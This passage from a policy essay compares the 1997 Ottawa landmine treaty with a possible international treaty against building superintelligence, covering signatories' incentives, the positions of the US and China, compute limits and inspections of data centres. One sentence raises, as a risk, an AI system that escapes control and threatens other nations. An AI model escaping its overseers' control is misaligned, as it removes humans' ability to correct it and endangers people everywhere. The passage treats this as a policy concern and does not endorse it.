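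A more basic difference is that the countries that signed in 1997 had mines of their own. They could destroy stockpiles, close factories and clear fields, and each step made somebody safer even though Russia and China did nothing. If 160 countries promised not to build superintelligence, hardly any would have to change their plans, and an American or Chinese system that escaped control would threaten them just as much as before. Armies could also replace mines with other weapons, whereas the American and Chinese governments regard frontier AI as a source of economic and military power that they cannot do without.

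An Ottawa-style treaty could still govern what happens on its members' own territory. Members could agree not to host training runs above a set limit, and to inspect large data centres, such as the one Meta is building in Alberta, to check compliance. At first companies would train their models in the United States instead. But if Washington imposed its own limits, the treaty would leave those companies with fewer places to move to.
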